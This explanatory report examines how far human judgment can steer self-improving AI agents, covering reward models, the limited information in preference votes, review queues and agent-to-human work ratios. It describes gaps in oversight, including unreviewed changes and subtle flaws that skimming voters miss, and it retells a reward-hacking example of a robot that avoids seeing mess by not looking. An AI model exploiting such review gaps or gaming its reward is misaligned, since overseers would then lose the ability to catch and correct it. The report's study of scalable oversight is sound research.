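# Limits on human input to self-improving AI systems, and ways to raise them

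## What is the human-input gap in self-improving AI?

The human-input gap is the difference between the number of human judgments needed to steer an AI system's improvement reliably and the number people can make carefully in the same time. The gap matters now because AI developers hand much of the work of building AI systems to AI agents, models that run code, use tools and pursue a goal for hours or days with little help. An agent can write, train and test a new version of a system overnight, but a person checking whether the new version is better in the right way can read its outputs no faster than before.

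Human input covers whatever information people supply on purpose to steer the improvement: goals, ratings, corrections, approvals and written standards. (The books and web pages on which developers first train a language model also come from people, but their writers weren't steering anything, so that text doesn't count.)

### One turn of the loop

A self-improvement loop is a repeated cycle in which AI agents propose a change to an AI system, test it, keep or reject it, and start again. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs a miniature version with every model it releases. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the exercise. Staff hand Claude some code that trains a small AI model and ask for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and goes round again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a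 threefold speedup; by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (These multiples depend heavily on how much slack the starting code contains, so they are a poor guide to the speed of real training runs.)

A full turn has five steps, and people can enter at any of them.

1. Set a goal. Somebody decides what "better" will mean. Anthropic's staff chose speed, and chose the correctness checks, before Claude wrote a line.
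2. Propose a change. The agent suggests new training data, different code or new instructions for the system. People may offer ideas or strike out bad ones.
3. Train or edit. The agent carries out the change. People come in when the step needs their permission, say to use expensive hardware, or their help when a run crashes.
4. Evaluate. The verdict can come from an automatic check (a test that needs no judgment at the time it runs, such as a stopwatch or a proof checker), from an AI evaluator (an AI system that scores outputs in place of a person, or to help one), or from a person.
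5. Keep or reject. A person or a fixed rule decides whether the changed system replaces the old one.

Without step 5, picking the best version, a loop can easily go backwards. *RSIBench-Data* (2026), a benchmark in which agents devise training data for a model over repeated rounds, counted 23 cases where the agent carried on after reaching its best score of the run. In 18 of them the last attempt scored below that peak, and in the other five it matched it. An agent that always built on its latest version would have lost its best work in most of those cases. Step 5 also depends on the evaluation before it, so if the score measures the wrong thing, the loop will keep the wrong version.

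Developers differ in how much of this they leave to machines. *CARE* (2026), a paper on self-improving customer-service agents, cites a taxonomy with three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each update. With a human on the loop, updates happen automatically, but people oversee them and control what goes into use. A closed loop runs without human intervention. The taxonomy also separates bounded loops, which test every update against fixed outside criteria, from open-ended loops, which can also change the improvement process. In an open-ended loop, standards that people wrote at the start may stop applying in later rounds.

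Recursive self-improvement is the special case in which the improved system carries out the next round. METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, notes that people use the phrase in different ways. Some apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for development with no people involved. In many current loops, the improved system does not carry out the next round. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, ten agents trained a separate, smaller model, and the agents' own models were left unchanged.

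### What people put in

| Kind of input | Example | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | "Make the assistant better at admitting doubt" | Before the first turn, and whenever priorities change |
| Comparing outputs | "Answer A is better than answer B" | Evaluation |
| Correcting work | A repaired script, a rewritten answer | During or after the agent's work |
| Approving actions | Yes or no to a training run or a release | Before training; at keep or reject |
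| Writing standards | A scoring guide for answers to medical questions | Before evaluation, then reused at every turn |

A count of human hours can mislead, because a goal or a standard may take days to write but then governs many turns, while a comparison or an approval takes a minute and usually settles one item. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem (the goal) and wrote the scoring guide (the standard), and the agents designed every experiment. This small amount of human input directed 800 cumulative hours of work, in which the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale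 models.

Most research is less tidy than that, and people keep making corrections along the way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It also sorted the agents' output by phase of research (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and found that only a minimal fraction was high-level planning.

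### How a comparison becomes training

Of all these inputs, preference comparisons have the best-developed methods for turning a human opinion into a change in a model. In a preference comparison, a person sees two outputs and says which is better. Suppose someone asks an assistant how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. Answer A is to blot the stain with cold water and try any cleaner on a hidden corner first, answer B is to pour on bleach, and the person picks A. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites earlier work in which asking people for comparisons was a more efficient way to teach a system than asking them to demonstrate the behaviour.

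Nobody can compare every pair of answers an assistant might give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge new outputs. The reward model gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of A minus the score of B. Say the untrained reward model scores the blotting answer 1 and the bleach answer 2. It predicts a 27% chance that the person picks A. The person picked A, so the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.27, about 1.3. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this penalty. Once the two scores have swapped, the prediction is 73% and the penalty is about 0.3. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) gives the general version for agents that act over many steps, where the total reward over a stretch of behaviour replaces the single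 score.

Once the reward model has learned from enough human comparisons, it can score answers without a person. The assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on human feedback. It applies a small number of human judgments, including the mistaken ones, to a very large number of outputs.

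### Two rates and three shortages

The human-input gap is the difference between how fast AI agents produce changes that need a human verdict and how fast people can review them. Suppose agents produce 100 such changes a day, and three reviewers each spend six hours a day reviewing, at twenty minutes per change. Each reviewer can properly examine 18 changes, so together they clear 54 a day, leaving a gap of 46. After twenty working days, 920 changes have either waited or gone through without proper review.

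Real cases are less clear, mostly because the first of those numbers isn't known in advance. Reliable steering doesn't require a judgment on every change, since one good standard might settle fifty of them. How many judgments a loop needs is an open question, as Huang and colleagues say of their own experiment. A loop can also include people without having a gap. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the researchers, the AI systems and the testing and deployment around them as one system. In this model, people can take a substantial part in a tightly closed loop, provided that someone or something evaluates and integrates the agents' contributions efficiently. But human review is one of the bottlenecks that can limit the loop as throughput rises. A team that keeps up with ten proposals a day may become the limiting factor at a thousand.

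People often confuse the human-input gap with three other shortages. Suppose an agent proposes deleting 40,000 examples from a model's training data because they look like duplicates.

- The reviewer never gets to the proposal, because thirty others came in before it. There are too few judgments.
- The reviewer opens it and presses "approve". A judgment now exists, but it carries little information. The agent cannot tell from one "yes" whether the reviewer liked the filtering rule, or tolerated it this once, or would have objected to half of the deletions if there had been a box to say so.
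- The reviewer spends the whole afternoon on it and still can't tell whether the deleted examples include the only ones that cover some rare drug interaction. The judgment is one that this reviewer is not competent to make.

More reviewers would clear the backlog, and a comment box might collect more information than a "yes". Neither helps a reviewer who can't tell whether the AI's work is good. If a thousand reviewers share the same blind spot, combining their judgments would give a precise but wrong answer.

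Researchers discuss much of this under the name scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, traces the problem to two practical challenges: the high cost of having people evaluate a system frequently, and the difficulty of judging complex work such as summaries of whole books, intricate code or weather forecasts. The theoretical work concentrates on difficulty. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which a function that is hard for people to compute, but easy for an AI, encodes what people truly prefer. Extra reviewing hours don't help much in that world. People need some way to certify an answer that they could not have found. (The paper's own complaint is that this literature skips the question of how a model comes to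 learn the right function in the first place.)

### Why ask people at all

One response is for researchers to remove themselves from the loop wherever an objective metric exists. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, drew this conclusion from his work on GPT-2, a small language model. He spent months hand-tuning its training setup, then let an agent work on it for a single night, and the agent found adjustments he had missed. He doesn't expect the gains to carry over smoothly to "softer" areas that are harder to measure.

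That condition about metrics matters most, because an automatic check measures only what its designer put into it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) retells the story of a household robot that is rewarded for not observing any mess, which it can achieve by not looking. No unit test can settle whether an assistant should be blunt or gentle with someone who is grieving, or whether a laboratory should spend next month on speed or on honesty. The answers depend on what people value, and people are the only original source of that information, even if each vote or rating captures only part of it.

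A separate argument is that people are still better than agents at choosing research directions. The evidence is decent but ageing. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* covers a test in which agents spent up to six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the results and rejected both. The agents could read the literature and run hundreds of experiments, but they had trouble deciding which hypothesis deserved a week of computing and recognising when an approach had failed. Anthropic's own measurements suggest that the gap is closing. The company asked its models for a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion over the researcher's actual move 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's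 move had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

The argument that self-improving AI needs human input because people are more competent may well stop holding as systems improve. The argument that it needs human input to reflect people's values seems more likely to last. A more capable system might predict what people want very well, but somebody would still have to check the prediction against actual people.

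### From simulated robots to automated research

The cleaning robot comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning. One of them, "scalable supervision", concerns an objective that is "too expensive to evaluate frequently". For instance, an owner might be able to tell a clean home from a dirty one but be unable to inspect every room after every sweep.

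A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) offered a practical answer. Non-experts compared pairs of short stretches of behaviour, from Atari games and from simulated robots learning to move. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough to solve the tasks, and about an hour of human time could teach a complex new behaviour. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed reward modelling as a general research direction, and Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Both were meant for tasks that people can't easily judge unaided.

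In those early experiments, the scarce human judgments concerned the behaviour of one system, which a person could assess at a glance. Human researchers did everything else, including designing the training method, writing the code and deciding what to try next, so the research moved at a pace people could follow. AI agents now do some of this work. In OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, though part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an eleven-week METR investigation, which concluded that Anthropic had made roughly two years' worth of progress in one year, mostly thanks to AI, with human researchers still in control.

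People now have to judge the research as well as the finished model, including whether an experiment was sound, whether a result is real, and whether a line of work deserves more computing power. They also have to check ordinary code. Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

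## How much can one human judgment tell a learning system?

When a person says which of two answers is better, a learning system gets at most one bit of information, and usually much less. In information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, one bit is what a yes or no conveys when both were equally likely beforehand, so it halves the possibilities. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so picking one of eight takes three. In the game of Twenty Questions, twenty well-chosen questions can single out one thing from about a million, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

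A judgment with only two possible answers gives at most one bit, whether it is a comparison, an approval or a pass mark. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, points out that under pass-or-fail rewards, two chains of reasoning with quite different mistakes can both score zero, and the score doesn't show where either went wrong.

A small amount of information can still be worth a lot. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) analyzes the case of a developer who trains several versions of a model and keeps one. Choosing among eight finished versions conveys at most three bits. But if there are two versions, one perfect and one hopeless, a single bit is enough to get the perfect one. The number of bits measures how many possibilities a judgment can rule out, but the value of ruling them out depends on what they were.

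### What a noisy vote conveys

Suppose model A is better than model B, in the sense that people prefer its answers more often than not, and that a voter picks the better model 64% of the time. Before anyone votes, the odds are even. After one vote for A they are 64 to 36, which is some progress but not much. The uncertainty that remains is the entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For p = 0.64, the two terms are 0.41 and 0.53, so 0.94 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The vote therefore conveyed about 0.06 bits. A voter who picks the better model 90% of the time conveys 0.53 bits per vote, and one who picks it 51% of the time conveys about 0.0003. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* uses an equivalent formula to score people's drawings, where p is the share of correct pixels.

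The 0.06 bits are information about which *model* is better. The voter may be quite certain about the two answers, and a reward model trained on that pair may get close to a full bit about it. Most of the information is lost in going from answers to models, because the worse model sometimes writes the better answer and because voters want different things. A self-improvement loop has to infer which model is better from such answers whenever it selects which version to keep.

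### Votes needed to confirm an improvement

The formula that turned reward-model scores into a predicted preference is the Bradley–Terry model. Chatbot leaderboards usually write it on a 400-point scale like the one for chess ratings. If A's rating is D points above B's, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Ratings and reward-model scores differ only in their units, with one unit of reward-model score equal to about 174 rating points. With a lead of 100 points, A wins 64% of votes, and with a lead of 10 points, it wins 51.4%.

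How many votes does it take to tell the two models apart? The usual convention allows a 5% chance of announcing a difference between equal models, and asks for an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a difference that exists. With p as the better model's true win rate, the standard approximation is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For a 100-point gap, the top of the fraction is about 1.38 and the bottom is 0.14. The ratio is 9.9, and squaring it gives 98 votes. For a 10-point gap, the top hardly changes, but the bottom shrinks to 0.0144, so the result is about 9,500 votes.

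| Rating gap | Votes won by the better model | Bits per vote | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 0.20 | 27 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.057 | 98 |
| 50 | 57% | 0.015 | 380 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 0.0037 | 1,520 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 0.0006 | 9,480 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 0.00015 | 37,900 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives between 5 and 6 bits in every row. The answer to "which model is better?" contains only one bit, but getting it reliably takes several bits of votes, since later votes mostly repeat what earlier ones showed.

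Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many votes, because the random error in a measured win rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a lower bound of the same form for any test that uses independent votes, so a better statistical test would not avoid this scaling. Ties add to the number of comparisons needed. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, 31% were ties. At that rate, collecting 9,480 decisive votes would take about 13,700 comparisons.

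This is a problem for a loop that improves a system in small steps. If the agents raise a model by 100 points in one jump, about 100 votes will confirm the gain. If they get there in ten steps of 10 points, people will need about 95,000 votes in total to confirm every step to the same standard. People could instead compare only the last version with the first, which again takes about 100 votes, but then nobody knows which of the ten changes helped and which did harm.

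A loop doesn't have to meet the standards of a scientific journal, though. It could collect 100 votes on each change and keep whichever version is ahead. With a true gap of 10 points, that rule picks the better version about 61% of the time, a small advantage over guessing that adds up over many rounds. Whether 61% is good enough depends on the consequences of a wrong choice. It probably is if a wrong choice only wastes an evening of computing, but probably isn't if some wrong choices make an assistant slightly more willing to mislead people. Agents with a limited supply of human votes, like those in *RSI Arena*, have to make this trade-off between saving votes and avoiding wrong choices for every change they test.

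### When an even split hides a large difference

The calculation so far takes the size of the gap as given and assumes that votes are noisy but unbiased measurements of it. Xing questions the second assumption. A vote can split 50–50 because the two answers are about equally good, or because one is much worse in a way that few voters notice. For example, one of two summaries of a drug trial might get the dose wrong in its fourth paragraph. If most voters skim, the votes will come out nearly even, and a Bradley–Terry model will give the two summaries nearly equal scores.

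Xing writes the log-odds of a vote as η + βΔ. Δ is the difference a voter would see after proper thought, β measures how much of that difference registers in practice, and η covers habits such as preferring the first answer or the more familiar format. The standard Bradley–Terry model has no separate terms for β or η. When β and η are both zero, each vote is a coin toss, which is as unpredictable as a vote can be but gives the system no information. When β is small but positive, the information per vote is proportional to β², so voters who are half as attentive have to cast four times as many votes to provide the same information.

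Votes alone can't separate the size of a difference (Δ) from how fully voters notice it (β). A large difference that voters half notice can produce the same win rate as a small one that they notice fully. Voters tend to miss the flaws that safety researchers worry about most, such as a subtle error in a confident answer.

 

Xing also looked for these effects in data. In one experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the right answer each time. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and almost nothing (0.0001 bits) about how much closer. The most sensitive participant's choices responded six times as strongly to the same difference as the least sensitive participant's. Response times carried some information about the size of the difference, 0.035 bits per choice,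 because people took about 2.2 seconds over ties and 1.4 seconds over the easiest pairs. Judging essays is very different from judging tilted bars, though, and a slow judgment of an essay may only mean that the essay was long.

Uneven attention can put models in the wrong order. Suppose model A is better than B, and B is better than C. Voters prefer A to B 60% of the time. They also prefer A to C only 60% of the time, because A's advantage over C is hard to see, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority is right on every pair, but with 100 votes per pair, B gets 128 wins to A's 120, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first.

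Xing found signs of this kind of inconsistency in the Chatbot Arena votes. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained, and no single set of ratings could explain them at the 1% significance level. The misfit was small, about 0.0013 bits per vote after a rough correction for noise. By Xing's own formula that corresponds to a typical error of about 15 rating points per pair, which hardly matters for a 100-point gap but is larger than a 10-point one. A direct contest between two versions avoids the problem, whereas a ranking that relies on their results against other models doesn't. (Uneven attention isn't the only possible cause, since the votes also mix different people and different questions.)

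### How fast people can judge

Votes take time, mostly because people have to read before they vote. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a survey of how fast people process information, lists a rate of 28 to 45 bits per second for reading English. For typing, the paper assumes five characters per word and about one bit per character, since English is so predictable. The same conversion puts reading at roughly 340 to 540 words a minute. Reading two 400-word answers once, without any checking, would take a minute and a half to two and a half minutes.

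At two minutes a vote, one person needs a little over three hours to confirm a 100-point gap. Confirming a 10-point gap takes 316 hours, or about 53 working days at six hours a day. Carefully comparing two research reports or two large code changes would take far longer per vote.

Zheng and Meister's best-known estimate is that human behaviour in general runs at about 10 bits per second, which is lower than their reading rate. They consider how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring differences that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, at about one bit each, which gives about 10 bits per second. A champion who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspected it for 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the champion took in about 65 bits at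 nearly 12 bits per second. Memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards came out at 18 bits per second, and memorising a string of ones and zeros at 5.

Meister argues in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that the typist's fingers don't set the limit, because perception without movement runs at about the same rate, as the cube inspection suggests. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and walking. Sauerbrei accepted the estimate for conscious tasks, though, and judging an AI system's work is mostly a conscious task.

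A more serious difficulty in using the number is that it depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a paper comparing animal communication with human speech, cites estimates of about 39 bits per second for speech as a stream of sounds and about 13 for speech as a stream of words. The estimates in Zheng and Meister's own table range from about 5 to 50. A factor of five is trivial when explaining why the senses take in a hundred million times more information than behaviour uses, as they want to do, but it would matter a lot when planning how many reviewers to hire.

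But even an exact figure wouldn't give a rate of judgment. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the 10 bits per second measure how quickly a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a particular task. A typist's bits determine which letter comes next, but not whether the manuscript is any good. Over two minutes, 10 bits per second is 1,200 bits, yet a vote at the end of those two minutes holds at most one. If the question is which of two models 100 points apart is better, the vote holds only 0.06 bits, or about 0.0005 bits per second. The people judging tilted bars reached around 0.2 bits per second, but their task was very simple and had a definite right answer.

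*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats feedback as two channels in series. People first turn what they want into a judgment, then turn the judgment into a signal such as a vote. The information that gets through can't exceed the capacity of the narrower channel. A written comment would make the second channel wider than an "approve" button does, but it wouldn't recover a flaw the reviewer never noticed, because that flaw was lost in the first channel.

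### Do more votes eventually remove the error?

If people's mistakes were independent, they would average out, and enough labels could make the chance of a wrong majority as small as anyone liked. *Minority Reports* (2025), a study of the cost of labelling data, shows that the number of labels needed grows only logarithmically as the acceptable chance of error shrinks. When each label has a 64% chance of being right, roughly every 56 extra labels cut the chance of a wrong majority by a factor of ten.

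Wrong votes do more harm when a model trains on individual votes than when the votes are counted. Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback—truth gap*, trained neural networks on data with 40% of the labels deliberately wrong, close to the 36% of votes that go to the worse model at a 100-point gap. The networks memorised many of the wrong labels and became more accurate on the training data than on new data. This difference disappeared when the labels were clean. These were ordinary networks trained on tables of data, so the numbers may not apply to reward models, but a developer can't assume that training will average out the errors.

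Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, makes a much stronger claim: that a system which learns only from people keeps a certain amount of error however much data it gets, however large it is and however well it trains. The theorem says

lim inf E*(fₙ) ≥ γ > 0

where fₙ is the model after training on n human signals, and E* is how much worse it does on the true target than the best model available. It rests on three assumptions, plus some technical conditions.

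1. Everything the learner finds out about the target during training comes through people.
2. Training works perfectly in the long run, so the model ends up doing as well as possible by the human signals.
3. Any model that does as well as possible by the human signals falls short on the true target by at least γ, and γ is greater than zero.

The error floor follows from these assumptions only because the third one already contains it. In the proof, training finds a model that is best by human standards, and every such model is worse than the true best by at least γ, so the trained model is too. The proof doesn't show that limited bandwidth *causes* a positive γ. If human votes were noisy but right on average, the best model by human standards could also be the true best, in which case γ would be zero and the theorem wouldn't apply.

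The paper repeats the argument in six mathematical frameworks, most of which also assume the gap. It tries to avoid that assumption in one result, which states that whenever people's bias varies from one behaviour to another, optimising for their approval must lead to a worse outcome. This is false as stated. If people exaggerate so that their scores double every true difference, their bias varies from one behaviour to another, but the behaviour with the highest score is still the best one.

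The version based on information theory is more substantial. If the feedback contains less information than it takes to specify the target accurately, no learner can recover the rest from it. This is true as long as "the feedback" means all the feedback about that target. Cao proves a similar minimum error rate that extra labels can't reduce, but in that proof the learner gets only one signal about each target. With 1,024 equally likely targets and a single one-bit answer, Cao's bound implies that the learner must be wrong at least 80% of the time. If the learner gets answers to more questions about the same target, as in Twenty Questions, the information accumulates until the minimum error rate falls to zero. People can answer many questions about a stable preference, such as how cautious an assistant should be with medical advice, but a new research result every hour is closer to Cao's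 case because each result is a new target.

Rodriguez Dominguez's experiments don't settle the question either. On real preference data, the reward models trained only on human comparisons picked the preferred answer between 35% and 46% of the time. Random guessing would get 50%, so something other than a limit on human information was probably lowering their accuracy. Their accuracy also mostly kept rising as the training data grew from 2,000 to 16,000 comparisons, whereas an error floor would make it level off. In a test on school mathematics problems, adding a second signal raised accuracy from 70% to 100%, but that signal was whether the answer was correct.

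In some cases there are better reasons to expect a floor. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which compares human and AI annotators, works out what error would remain with an unlimited number of human raters. Their independent mistakes average out, leaving their average bias and the variation they share. The wrong dose in the drug-trial summary, for example, would survive if nearly every voter skimmed past it. The size of the shared error differs from task to task, and measuring it requires some evidence about the right answer that doesn't come from the same raters.

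## How far has human input fallen behind the agents?

Even if a human judgment told a learning system everything it needed, the work would have to wait until someone made that judgment. Agents at Anthropic and OpenAI now run for several hours for every hour an employee works, and a study of Anthropic's workforce concludes that human attention limits what the agents get done. The number of missing judgments is harder to estimate, because the published figures mostly count hours, sessions and lines of code rather than decisions.

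### The part that doesn't speed up

Suppose a research project takes ten working days. People spend two of them choosing experiments and checking results, and the other eight go to writing and running code. If agents do those eight days' work ten times faster, it takes 0.8 days, so the whole project takes 2.8 days and is about 3.6 times as fast as before. If the agents are a hundred times faster, the project takes 2.08 days. Even if they finished instantly, it would still take two days, so agents can't make the project more than five times as fast.

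This is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. When people do a share h of the work and agents speed up the rest k times,

speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Human work grows from 20% of the project's duration to 71% when the agents are ten times faster, and to 96% when they are a hundred times faster, even though people work at the same speed as before. OpenAI expects a similar shift in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of the researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

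The formula treats the two days of human work as fixed, but faster agents may change that. They produce more code and experiments to check. If checking and choosing grow from two days to four, the project takes 4.8 days, only about twice as fast as with no agents. If people check less instead, the ceiling on the speedup rises, but more mistakes may go uncaught.

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that employees produced more as they adopted AI tools, but some kinds of work sped up much more than others. Between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer rose about 5.1-fold, contracts processed per legal employee 3.1-fold, deals per salesperson 1.7-fold and hires per recruiter 1.4-fold. Hiring involves interviews and candidates who may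 take a week to decide, and agents can't do much to speed up either. If agents had made everything else in recruiting instantaneous, a 1.4-fold gain would mean that the human part was about 70% of the original work. The share that needs humans is probably lower, since recruiters are unlikely to have handed over everything they could.

### A reviewer with a queue

Amdahl's law leaves out the time that finished work spends waiting for a free reviewer. Suppose one reviewer needs five minutes per item on average, and eleven agents each produce one item an hour. The reviewer can handle twelve items an hour, but items still queue because they arrive irregularly. When three arrive at once, two have to wait, and the reviewer can't make use of minutes that went idle earlier.

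In the simplest model of such a queue, items arrive at random and review times vary at random around the average. With N agents, an item's review ends, on average, 60/(12 − N) minutes after the item arrives.

| Agents | Reviewer busy | Average time to clear an item | Items waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 5 |
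| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 11 |
| 12 | 100% | no stable value | no stable value |

Going from six agents to nine adds ten minutes to the average turnaround, and going from ten to eleven adds thirty. With eleven agents, the reviewer has five free minutes an hour, but the average item waits 55 minutes for a five-minute review, an hour in total. If every review took exactly five minutes, that total would fall to about 33 minutes, but the reviewer still couldn't keep up with twelve agents. So a team that wants quick answers has to leave its reviewers idle some of the time, which can be hard to justify to whoever pays them.

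All of this assumes that agents start new work while their earlier items wait. If they stop until they get an answer, the queue can't grow longer than the number of agents, and the shortage leaves agents idle instead. With sixty agents and the same reviewer, each agent would get its five minutes of review once every five hours. It would work for one of those hours and spend the other four waiting or under review.

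### How many agents can one person run?

Robot operators ran into this limit long before language-model agents existed. Human–robot interaction researchers Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once. It depends on how long a robot works acceptably without attention (neglect time) and how long a person needs to get it working again (interaction time).

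fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

An agent that works for an hour and then needs five minutes of a person's attention gives a fan-out of 65/5, or 13. (The queue had room for only eleven because its items arrived at random, while this formula assumes the agents take turns.) If the person also needs five minutes to remember what that agent was doing, the interaction time doubles and the fan-out drops to 7.

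Some evidence suggests that neglect times have grown. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked between human messages. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. At five minutes of attention per turn, that would raise the fan-out from 6 to 10, but only for the longest turns. The figure didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious requests contributed to the rise. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

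An agent can spend 45 minutes on the wrong problem, so success rates on real work matter more here than the length of a turn, and they are lower than benchmarks suggest. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed about half of the tasks that would take a person 16 hours. At OpenAI in October, agents finished a similar share of research tasks unaided only when the tasks were two to four hours long. Naam argues from such in-house data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly exaggerate how long a task agents can handle. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the models and tasks differ, but OpenAI's is probably the better guide to how long a researcher can leave an agent alone.

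Both figures measure how long a *person* would take, though, and agents are faster. In an incident Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found and fixed the cause in about two hours. A person would have needed an estimated two to three days, but the engineer was free only for the two hours Claude took. If future agents do the same work in twenty minutes, they'll need new instructions every twenty minutes, and the fan-out at five minutes of attention will fall from 25 to 5. So faster agents reduce the number that one person can keep busy, unless they can also take on longer tasks.

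By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least sixteen, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Someone who does nothing but look after sixteen agents has less than four minutes an hour for each. However, the agent counts are daily peaks rather than averages, and OpenAI's earlier count of the same kind included helpers that other agents had started, some of which may never need a person's attention.

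### Agent hours and human hours

Agents at both companies began working more hours than people during 2026. Anthropic's agents together passed its employees in hours worked in March, according to the workforce study quoted in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* By August, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every employee hour, and 19 in the research departments. These ratios exclude autonomous agents, so the full ratios must be higher.

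Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, they did 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in October they did 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as in May. That figure is per calendar day, so it comes to about eight agent-workdays per working day for somebody who works five days a week. The ratio therefore seems to have more than doubled in the two months from mid-August.

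eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The other ratios shouldn't be read as numbers of extra researchers either, and none of them measures how many human judgments the agents need. An agent that watches a training run overnight may log eight hours and need one decision in the morning, while one that rewrites shared code in ten minutes may take up someone's whole afternoon. Monitoring training runs is one of the uses that grew most at OpenAI between January and August, and agents do it unaided 79% of the time, so some of the growth in hours probably added little to the demand for human input.

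Usage also varies widely around the average. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. By October the figures were $2,400 and $23,000. If human attention is the limit, the heaviest users should hit it first, but their usage grew fastest in October.

### What are the agents waiting for?

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports the Anthropic study's finding that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. (The title is an employee's description of the job.) Taken at face value, this means that even if agents worked instantly, the average session would be only a fifth shorter.

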